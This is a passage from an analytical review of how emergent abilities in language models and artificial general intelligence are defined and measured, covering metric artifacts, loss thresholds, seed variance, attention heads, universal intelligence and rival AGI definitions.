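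Emergence combines three ideas. Novelty means large models can do a task that small models cannot do at all. Sharpness means the change happens over a narrow range of sizes. Unpredictability means nobody could have predicted the change from the small models' results. Wei and colleagues' one-sentence definition mentions only novelty. They derive unpredictability from it, and they introduce sharpness when they describe performance curves that stay near chance up to a threshold and then climb.

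Novelty, sharpness and unpredictability don't always occur together. If a family of models scored zero on a task up to a billion parameters and then gained one point with every doubling in size, the ability would be novel but not sharp. Water turns to steam sharply at 100°C, but the change is predictable. Two people who define "emergent" by different properties can therefore agree about a curve and still disagree about whether it shows emergence.

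### Ten tokens in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the reported jumps came from the scoring rule. It defines emergence as a sharp and unpredictable change in a model's outputs as size grows, so an ability would not count as emergent just because it was new.

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token may be a word, part of a word or a digit. The model's cross-entropy loss is lower when it gives more probability to the correct next token, and earlier work had found that this loss falls smoothly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the trend with a power law,

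$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss per token, $N$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and earns a mark only if every one of them is right, a rule known as exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a mark is about $p^L$. For answers of ten tokens it works out like this:

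| Chance of getting each token right ($p$) | Chance that all ten are right ($p^{10}$) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The exact-match score gains 11 percentage points when $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but 80 points when $p$ rises from 0.8 to 0.99, a smaller increase in $p$. The last column falls steadily.

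Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with $p = 0.5$ gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so a test of 100 questions would give it a score of zero about 91% of the time, and the ability would look entirely absent. The length of the answers matters too. Under the power law, a model family reaches 50% on exact match at the size

$$N_{1/2} = c\left(\frac{L}{\ln 2}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ were −0.5, a model family would need models 100 times larger to reach 50% on ten-token answers than on one-token answers. The size at which an ability "emerges" would then depend partly on how long the test's answers are.

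The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate per-digit accuracy from real scores. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a test of three-digit addition on which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If each answer is three independent digits, the chance of getting a single digit right is the cube root of the score, which gives about 22%, 43% and 93%. The rise from 43% to 93% looks less dramatic than the one from 8% to 80%, given that the larger model is 13 times the size.

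### Changing the score and keeping the answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring. As the models got larger, exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped, while token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, improved smoothly. They then generated more test questions and found that all four models scored above chance even on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

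Other developers had not released their models, so the team used those models' published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list that Wei had labelled by hand, two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a mark if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, so a small rise in that probability can turn a zero into a one. The 92% figure would be stronger evidence if it were reported with the share of all BIG-Bench results that used these two metrics, because more jumps of every kind will appear on a widely used metric.

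"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" warns that a search through enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find some jumps in performance by chance. It puts the number of combinations at about a million. The figures it gives (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families) multiply to only 88,000, but that is still enough to expect some jumps by chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues gave the most direct demonstration that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. This doesn't prove that every published jump arose that way, and they say explicitly that they haven't shown that language models lack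 emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match could disguise gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even in models whose scores were still near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because many multiple-choice tasks also showed jumps, and those tasks aren't graded on long strings of tokens. But multiple-choice grading also has a threshold, which partly answers their objection.

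### When nine digits out of ten are useless

Someone who uses a model to copy ten-digit account numbers into payment forms needs every digit to be correct, because a number with nine correct digits is as useless as one with none. As the per-digit accuracy $p$ rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the share of payments that go through rises from 11% to 90%. For this user, the model's change from useless to useful is real. Token edit distance measures the equally real improvement in per-digit accuracy that produces this change.

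The user's threshold can therefore be real even when the metric is smooth. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the question is partly what a metric means for mastery of the task, not just its mathematical form. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and knew of no study of whether people judge model outputs by thresholds. Two researchers could have every answer from every model, calculate both scores, and still disagree about whether the ability emerged, so much of the dispute is about definitions.

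Unpredictability, by contrast, concerns what a forecaster could have known. Smooth progress on single tokens helps with forecasting, but it does not determine the exact-match score, because real errors are not independent. A model that gets 90% of tokens right on ten-token answers scores 35% if its errors are independent, 90% if they all fall in the same answers, and 0% if every answer contains exactly one. A forecaster therefore has to know how errors cluster and whether the clustering changes with model size. Wei and colleagues found that they could not use their loss curves to predict the model size at which a score would start to rise sharply.

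Of the three ideas in the definition, unpredictability matters most for safety. Schaeffer and colleagues mention the worry that larger models might acquire dangerous abilities without warning. A smooth measure that improves early could provide that warning, but only if someone has chosen it before the jump and checked that it forecasts the harmful outcome.

### Loss instead of size

Model size was already a poor guide to ability in 2022. Wei and colleagues listed 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Their definition, taken literally, doesn't fit an ability that a smaller model has and a larger one lacks. They suggested that better training data might explain PaLM's results, and that researchers could plot emergence against how well a model predicts ordinary text.

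Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built a new definition on this suggestion in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They call an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Pre-training loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text, and it falls when developers enlarge a model or train it for longer.

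The team trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got much the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. The four were MMLU and C-Eval, which contain multiple-choice exam questions, and an English and a Chinese version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues write the pattern as

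$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} f(\ell) & \text{if } \ell < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold, 0 stands for chance performance and $f$ rises as the loss $\ell$ falls.

To address the objection about metrics, Du and colleagues rescored the two exam sets with continuous measures, and the turning point remained. One measure was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, under which Schaeffer and colleagues had seen LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With four options, full confidence in a wrong answer scores 2, and giving every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can thus improve from 1.2 to 0.75 by becoming less sure of its wrong answers, without learning which answers are right. Before the threshold, the Brier score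 fell but got no better than 0.75. Du and colleagues did not rerun LaMDA, so their result shows how a smooth Brier curve can mislead, but not whether it did so for LaMDA.

The evidence for a turning point is good within this set of models, though narrow. Two of the four question sets are the same problems in two languages, and the team tried continuous measures only on the exam questions. The figure of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so it does not apply to other model families.

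The new definition also drops suddenness, which had been part of what people meant by the word. Scores climb gradually as loss falls below the threshold, so the curve has a bend where earlier reports had a jump. The definition keeps novelty and one kind of unpredictability. If all the models so far have a loss above $\eta$, they all score 0, and their scores contain no information about where $\eta$ lies. Du and colleagues found four cases of emergence if the word requires only a flat stretch followed by improvement, but none if it requires a sudden leap.

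### One training run per size

Nearly all these curves rely on one or a few training runs at each model size. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and two runs that differ only in the seed can turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds at each size to find out how much this matters.

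In one experiment, researchers trained models from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models generalising well to the longer sums and others failing. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. Anyone training only one model per size would often have seen a similar jump.

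Suppose a training run succeeds 20% of the time at the smallest model size, 50% at the next and 80% at the largest. Someone who trains one model of each size will see a single switch from failure to success 64% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.8$ for a switch at the middle size, and the same again for a switch at the largest), even though the probability of success rises steadily. The size at which the switch appears would vary with the random seed.

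The jumps are still not an effect of scoring, because the two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. Each model either had learned a method that worked on longer sums or had not. The clusters also appeared suddenly, when the networks reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. Networks with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. So there was a sharp minimum size for learning the task, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

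Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's results split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score for guessing among four options. All 80 versions of the larger model scored roughly 25% or more. The split was also clear on a continuous measure (p < 0.001). The two groups differed mostly in whether the model had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format, a modest ability. Resetting two layers also only imitates a fresh training run.

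These results create a new problem for Wei and colleagues' original definition, under which models of a given size either have an ability or lack it. If 40% of runs at some size produce a model that can add long numbers, the definition doesn't settle whether models of that size have the ability. One could require success in most runs, in at least one run, or in the run that produced the model a company sells, and each rule would give a different size at which the ability counts as emergent.

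### Sixteen attention heads

If a model suddenly gains an ability, something inside it should have changed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for that change in Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

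In one of the simple tasks, the model sees a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. In another, it has to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present when the model's most likely next token was correct, then searched the saved copies of the model for the first one that met this criterion.

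Models trained from different seeds learned to complete the repeated string at very different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a single training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. That probability is continuous, so a threshold in the scoring cannot explain the jump.

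Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when it predicts the next one. They compared the last copy of the model before the jump with the first copy after it. They made the earlier copy use the later copy's attention pattern in one head at a time, a technique called patching, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Patching the 16 most influential heads together recovered most of the improvement. In the repeated-string task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. Both had spread their attention almost evenly before the jump.

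This is causal evidence, because the team changed the attention patterns and the ability appeared early. However, the team had picked the 16 heads for their large effects, so they could be expected to do well together. A separate experiment with artificial data supports the explanation. A small network had to compute each output bit from a few particular input bits, and it made no progress for long stretches. When the team nudged its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task almost at once. The delay came from finding those bits, because the calculation itself was easy.

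Whether the change is sharp depends on what one averages over. For one model and one question, it was sudden, but its timing varied across seeds and, within one model, across questions of the same kind. An average over many models and questions would therefore rise more gradually, so the findings fit both a smooth overall loss curve and sudden individual gains. Baherwani and colleagues also measured sharpness mainly over the course of training, whereas Wei and colleagues measured it across model sizes. The Pythia models were tiny by current standards and the tasks were simple, so nobody yet knows whether more advanced abilities appear in the same way.

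*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes in continuous measures, several of which, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time. These experiments make it hard to argue that every jump is a by-product of scoring. They do not show that the jumps reported in 2022 were real, and Schaeffer and colleagues did explain some of those in that way.

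### Emergence without a jump

Krakauer and colleagues think that most research on emergent abilities in language models is not about emergence in the stricter sense used in physics and the study of complex systems. According to them, most of the roughly 100 papers covered in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with an ability that appears discontinuously as models or data grow. In the stricter sense, they argue, a system has emergent properties when a new and much shorter description is enough to predict its behaviour without most of the underlying detail.

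Fluids are an example of emergence. In principle, one could track the position and momentum of every molecule in a fluid, but fluid dynamics can predict its flow from a few bulk quantities, such as total mass and pressure. This kind of emergence doesn't require a sudden change. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explains how the model does a task without reference to individual weights.

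On this definition, a jump in scores is not enough to show emergence. A computer program that lacks its final loop may produce nothing useful until the programmer adds it. Performance then jumps, but nobody would call the result emergent. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that training may build abilities into a language model piece by piece in a similar way, so they want evidence from inside the network.

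An ability can also be a candidate for emergence without a larger model or a jump in performance. Researchers trained Othello-GPT only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it appears to have formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as a possible case of emergence, but they note that another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and they consider the evidence that the model relies on the representation weak. Deciding whether this case meets their definition therefore requires more experiments.

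The attention heads in Pythia are another candidate. "Look at the previous token, then copy what followed last time" is a short description of how a model completes a repeated string. But Baherwani and colleagues found that in the 410-million-parameter models, the lists of 16 influential heads for two examples of the task shared only about six heads on average. That is nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, but a description that needs many different heads for each new example would not be very compact. The patched heads also worked inside an otherwise complete network, so the experiment did not show that one could predict the model's answers from the heads alone.

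Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions for emergence: new organisation through scaling, rapid change that brings new organisation, compression, new basic building blocks, and generalisation. They call an ability emergent when at least some of these hold, but they do not specify how many, or how short a description must be to count as compression. Two researchers could therefore accept the definition, agree on everything that happens inside Othello-GPT, and still disagree about whether its ability is emergent.

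*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes an intermediate definition, which requires larger models to use a qualitatively different mechanism from smaller ones. This definition compares models of different sizes, as Wei and colleagues wanted, and depends on what happens inside the network, as Krakauer and colleagues' does. The disagreement then becomes about what counts as "qualitatively different".

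These definitions are explications in Carnap's sense, and they serve different purposes. Krakauer and colleagues' definition suits someone who wants to explain how a model works, and it stays close to what physicists mean. But a compact description found two years later is of little use to a safety team that wants to know whether the next model will surprise it. The team would do better to ask whether anyone can forecast the score it cares about, and it could do so without using the word "emergent".

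### Sorting the questions

A more modest remedy is to state the conditions under which an ability counts as emergent. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) treats emergence as a property of a model family, task, metric and prompt together, so the same ability can be emergent under exact match but not under edit distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds a check on subsets of the questions, because averaging over easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the term without such conditions. It introduces emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly beyond some scale, then reports that others dispute the suddenness.

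In the table below, the metric, the task and the model family are fixed for every question that experiments can settle.

| Question | What settles it | How, or which definitions disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Do the small models really score at chance? | Experiment | Ask many more questions |
| Does the jump remain under a particular continuous metric? | Experiment | Rescore the same answers |
| Does the chance of a successful run rise gradually with size? | Experiment | Train many seeds at each size |
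| Could anyone have forecast the large models' scores from the small ones'? | Experiment | Record forecasts before training, then compare |
| Does a change in attention cause the gain? | Experiment | Patch the attention patterns into an earlier copy |
| Does a model "have" an ability when its answers are nearly right? | Definition | Exact match requires a perfect answer; edit distance gives partial credit |
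| Is a flat stretch followed by a gradual climb emergence? | Definition | Yes for Du and colleagues; no for anyone who requires a sharp jump |
| Is an ability emergent if a smaller, better-trained model also has it? | Definition | It can be if loss is the yardstick, as for Du and colleagues; hard to say if size is |
| Is an ability present at a size where only some seeds learn it? | Definition | Depends on whether one run, most runs or the released model counts |
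| Is a sudden gain emergent if no compact internal description comes with it? | Definition | It can be for Wei and colleagues; no for Krakauer and colleagues |
| Can an ability that improves smoothly be emergent? | Definition | Yes for Krakauer and colleagues, if a compact description comes with it; no for Schaeffer and colleagues |

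## When a system counts as general

A claim of emergence usually concerns one ability at a time, but a claim that a system is general covers many, so whoever assesses it has to decide how to combine the results as well as what each one means. The best-known such claim is that a system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means that it can handle as wide a range of mental tasks as people can. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence.

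### Four choices behind the word

Judging whether a system is general requires choosing which tasks to include, how much weight to give each, how to combine the scores, and which people to compare the system with. Suppose everyone agrees on three tasks, each scored out of 100, and on the results for two systems. System A scores 95, 90 and 30, while System B scores 70 on all three.

| Rule for combining scores | System A | System B | More general |
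|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 71.7 | 70 | A |
| Geometric mean | 63.5 | 70 | B |
| Minimum | 30 | 70 | B |

The arithmetic mean lets a strong score make up for a weak one, point for point. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, penalises uneven results. The minimum depends only on the worst score.

Each rule suits some users. If the scores are success rates, a company that needs the three tasks done as separate jobs, in equal numbers, would complete more jobs with A. A company whose jobs each require all three tasks would complete more with B, about 34% compared with 26% for A if failures are independent. The two companies could agree on every score and still disagree about which system is more general.

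The weights matter as much as the rule. A leads on the arithmetic mean when each task counts for a third, but B leads if the third task counts for more than 36% and the other two share the rest equally. The choice of tasks can have the same effect. Splitting the third task into two tests, with A scoring 30 and B scoring 70 on each, lowers A's mean to about 61.

Which system passes then depends on the comparison group. Suppose that a typical adult scores 60 on each task and a well-educated adult scores 80. If "general" means matching a person on most tasks, A passes against either adult and B passes only against the typical one. If it means matching a person on every task, only B passes, and only against the typical adult. Majumdar (2026) objects in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" leaves this choice open, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. People also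 fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic.

Some researchers would refuse to combine the scores. Oldenburg and colleagues call them pluralists and give the example of desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where an animal can use landmarks. A pluralist sees no common scale on which to rank the ant's skill against a forest animal's. But almost every surviving species has some strategy that works in its own surroundings, and if all of these count as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes much.

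### When every definition gives the same answer

Suppose a third system, C, scores 96, 92 and 75. C dominates A and B, meaning that it beats both on each of the three tasks. It therefore comes first under the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the minimum and any other rule that rewards higher scores, however the tasks are weighted. People who disagree about whether A or B is more general will agree that C is more general than both.

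Evidence can therefore end a definitional dispute without changing anyone's definition. People don't have to agree on where "tall" begins to agree that someone 2.1 metres tall is tall. Some of the results C could have produced would have left the parties disagreeing under their own rules, but its actual results led them to the same verdict. This is a good reason to keep testing new systems even while people argue about what "general" means.

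Dominance establishes how the systems rank, but not whether C is general. Anyone who calls A or B general must also call C general, provided their rule favors higher scores. But someone who requires a system to match the well-educated adult on every task will still not call C general, because C's score of 75 is below the adult's 80. To end that dispute, a system would have to pass the strictest test that any of the parties uses.

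The argument also requires a fixed list of tasks. If A scores 50 on a fourth task and C scores 40, C no longer dominates A, and the choice of weights matters again.

Some measures of generality do not reward higher scores. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want researchers to measure how general a model is instead of asking whether it is intelligent. They first define generality as the model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. They then point out that two models can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. To capture this difference, they plot the success rate $\psi(h)$ against task difficulty $h$ and use the spread of the curve:

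$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar{h})^2\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the model solves, and a higher $\Gamma$ is meant to indicate a more general model. But a model that solves every task up to difficulty $H$ and none beyond it has an $S^2$ of $H^3/12$, so $\Gamma$ is about 1.22 if $H$ is 2 and about 0.11 if $H$ is 10. The model with an $H$ of 10 can do everything the other can and much more, and its average performance is higher, yet it counts as less general. $\Gamma$ may still be useful for comparing models that are equally capable overall, but replacing "intelligence" with "generality" has not removed the definitional problem.

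### Every world a computer could run

The most ambitious attempt to avoid choosing a list of tasks is to include all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Chess fits this pattern, and so does guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. They define the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

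$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of environment $\mu$. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts for 1/1,024 as much.

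Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on it. The usual answer to "2, 4, 6, 8, what comes next?" is 10, because the $k$th number is $2k$. But the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, and it scores higher under these weights as a result.

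An environment's complexity does not determine how hard it is. A very complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is easy, but Legg and Hutter still give it a small weight. They weight environments by complexity because they want to reward the correct use of Occam's razor, which concerns how simple a hypothesis is.

The measure gives sensible results in simple cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else, so its universal intelligence is very low. Legg and Hutter compare it with a basic learner that records which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one. This learner would play chess very badly but would earn some reward in many simple environments, so it scores higher.

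Legg and Hutter's formula fixes the tasks, the weights and the rule for combining scores, but it has no human comparison group. It gives each agent a number but sets no threshold for calling an agent general. Legg and Hutter do not know how high a person would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

Nobody can calculate the number exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. If people defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. They argue that it is better to keep the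 ideal definition and improve the tests. That is a reasonable answer to an evidential problem, since people who accept the formula can work on better approximations.

Knowing an agent's results in every environment would not settle disagreements about how much weight each environment should get. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simple environments so much weight.

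### Choosing the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They consider this a minor problem because a program for one machine can run on another with a translator, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to $K$. But the formula uses $K$ as an exponent, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to $2^{20}$, or about a million.

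In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how this affects the measure Hutter had helped invent. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all the environments it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left, and that in some environment going left leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. One can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. For any two agents that start with different actions, the same method can rank either one higher.

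A similar trick can favour any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing. The heavily weighted environment behaves normally while the agent keeps to the policy, but permanently stops all rewards once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call these weights a "dogmatic prior". On a measure that uses them, doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI agent that uses them will follow even a foolish policy, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and can score close to the minimum on the original measure.

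Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such machines are unnatural and discuss a rule meant to exclude them. Under this rule, a machine is acceptable only if short programs can translate between it and a standard machine in both directions. But somebody would have to choose the standard machine. The rule might also be too weak, because the translators for a dogmatic prior can be fairly short if the favoured policy is as simple as doing nothing. Markus Müller had earlier looked for a natural machine by studying how easily machines simulate one another, and found that his method had no solution.

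These worst cases show that agreeing on the formula leaves open a part of the definition that can decide the ranking. Nobody has checked whether two ordinary programming languages would rank real AI systems differently, because nobody can compute the scores.

Leike and Hutter also show that dominance cannot rank agents that behave differently if the task list contains every computable environment. When two agents first choose different actions, some environment rewards one choice for ever and punishes the other, and another environment does the opposite. Neither agent can therefore be at least as good as the other in every environment, so System C can dominate System A only on a restricted list of tasks.

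### General at which tasks?

Majumdar argues that it makes no sense to call a system AGI without specifying a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing time and tools. The system must then meet nine conditions relative to these specifications, including breadth, transfer from one task to another, robustness, autonomy, and accurate estimates of its own chance of success. Specifying the budget is useful because a system that fails with one attempt may pass with a thousand.

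Whether a system counts as general can depend on how a test distributes weight across tasks. If a system does one task well and another badly, it passes when all the weight is on the first and fails when all the weight is on the second. This proof uses extreme distributions that nobody would propose as a test of generality, so it does not show whether realistic distributions would also change the verdict.

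Another of Majumdar's results is more informative. If a system's score on task $j$ is $s_j$ and the task's weight is $w_j$, its average under the least favourable weights equals its lowest score:

$$\min_{w} \sum_j w_j s_j = \min_j s_j$$

For Systems A, B and C these figures are 30, 70 and 75. Someone who wants a guarantee that holds for all weights is in effect using the minimum rule. Majumdar takes the result to mean that no standard of expected performance can be independent of the distribution, but that is too strong for a fixed, finite list of tasks. If the pass mark is 70, for example, C passes whatever the weights.

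Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can remove a system's AGI status, but the proof relies on a substantial change. If the breadth condition allows a system to fail on 5% of tasks, the proof moves more than 5% of the weight onto a task that the system fails. A tiny change would be enough only for a system already close to the limit, such as one that fails on 4.9% of tasks. The claim is correct for such systems, and it applies to any definition with a sharp cutoff.

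Majumdar's last main result is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is AGI. This follows from a classical theorem about the limits of computation. The same theorem also rules out a program that correctly decides, for every possible program, whether it adds correctly. People still test calculators, and they settle for good evidence about the cases that matter to them.

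### What the rival definitions count

Aguilera Briones sorts the leading definitions of AGI by the kind of achievement each requires. The simplest requires performance, so a system qualifies if it does as well as people on most mental tasks. OpenAI's 2018 Charter requires economic substitution and describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this definition by being cheap and reliable, without thinking much like a person.

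*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis is how well a system performs, from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", and the other is whether its tasks are narrow or general. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately. They placed the frontier language models they assessed at "Emerging AGI", below "Competent AGI", the level that best matches what most people had meant by AGI.

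Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben also uses. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of ability, and adapt human psychological tests to measure it. The models they tested had "jagged" profiles: they did well in areas that depend on knowledge but had serious weaknesses elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. The tests' long history of use with people does not prove that they measure the same abilities in a machine.

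François Chollet's definition is based on how efficiently a system learns to do tasks it was not prepared for, which he tests with the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Critics worry that these benchmarks measure skill at one kind of puzzle. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on two of them with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and found that the model with the higher score often did not have the higher rating. This is evidence that the benchmarks predict popularity poorly, but whether popularity is related to generality depends on how generality is defined.

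Forecasts can vary widely with the definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) by 2047, and of the full automation of labour by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though many people would accept either milestone as AGI.

### Has AGI arrived?

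In *Nature* in 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that human-level intelligence is already here. Aguilera Briones examines a blunt argument, written for the analysis and not attributed to anyone, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The table uses sources from 2024 and 2025 to show how this argument fared under each definition.

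| Definition | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on chosen tasks | Passes, if the tasks are accepted as broad enough |
| OpenAI's Charter | Ability to replace paid work | Undecided without evidence about replacing workers |
| *Levels of AGI* | Depth and breadth of performance | "Emerging", which is short of "Competent" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Whole profile of human abilities | Fails because of gaps such as long-term memory |
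| Chollet | Efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | Fails on the 2025 results |

The claim passed only under a definition based on performance. It sounds stronger because it mentions the well-educated adult, whom Hendrycks and colleagues also use for comparison. They require a system to match this person across the whole profile, whereas the claim requires only better results on many tasks. System A beats the well-educated adult on two tasks out of three and falls far short on the other, so it would meet the claim's standard but not theirs.

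Someone who believes that AGI has arrived can reply that the stricter definitions require the wrong things, and that a system able to do most of what an educated person is paid to do should not also need a human-like memory or a talent for odd puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force. But it is an argument for choosing a performance or economic definition, so people have to assess it as one, and another benchmark result would not refute it.

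Other parts of the disagreement do depend on evidence. The verdict under OpenAI's Charter is undecided, and good data on how much work AI systems can take over could change that. The verdict that systems fail Chollet's definition is based on the best entry in a 2025 competition, which solved 24% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That figure is now a poor guide to the strongest models, since GPT-6 Astra's best score on the later ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

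### Judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones's main proposal is DAF-AGI, a method for assessing definitions of AGI. It scores a definition as low, partial or high on each of five criteria: whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it is clear about the role of autonomy, whether it specifies the standard of comparison, and whether its rule keeps the same meaning over time.

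| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
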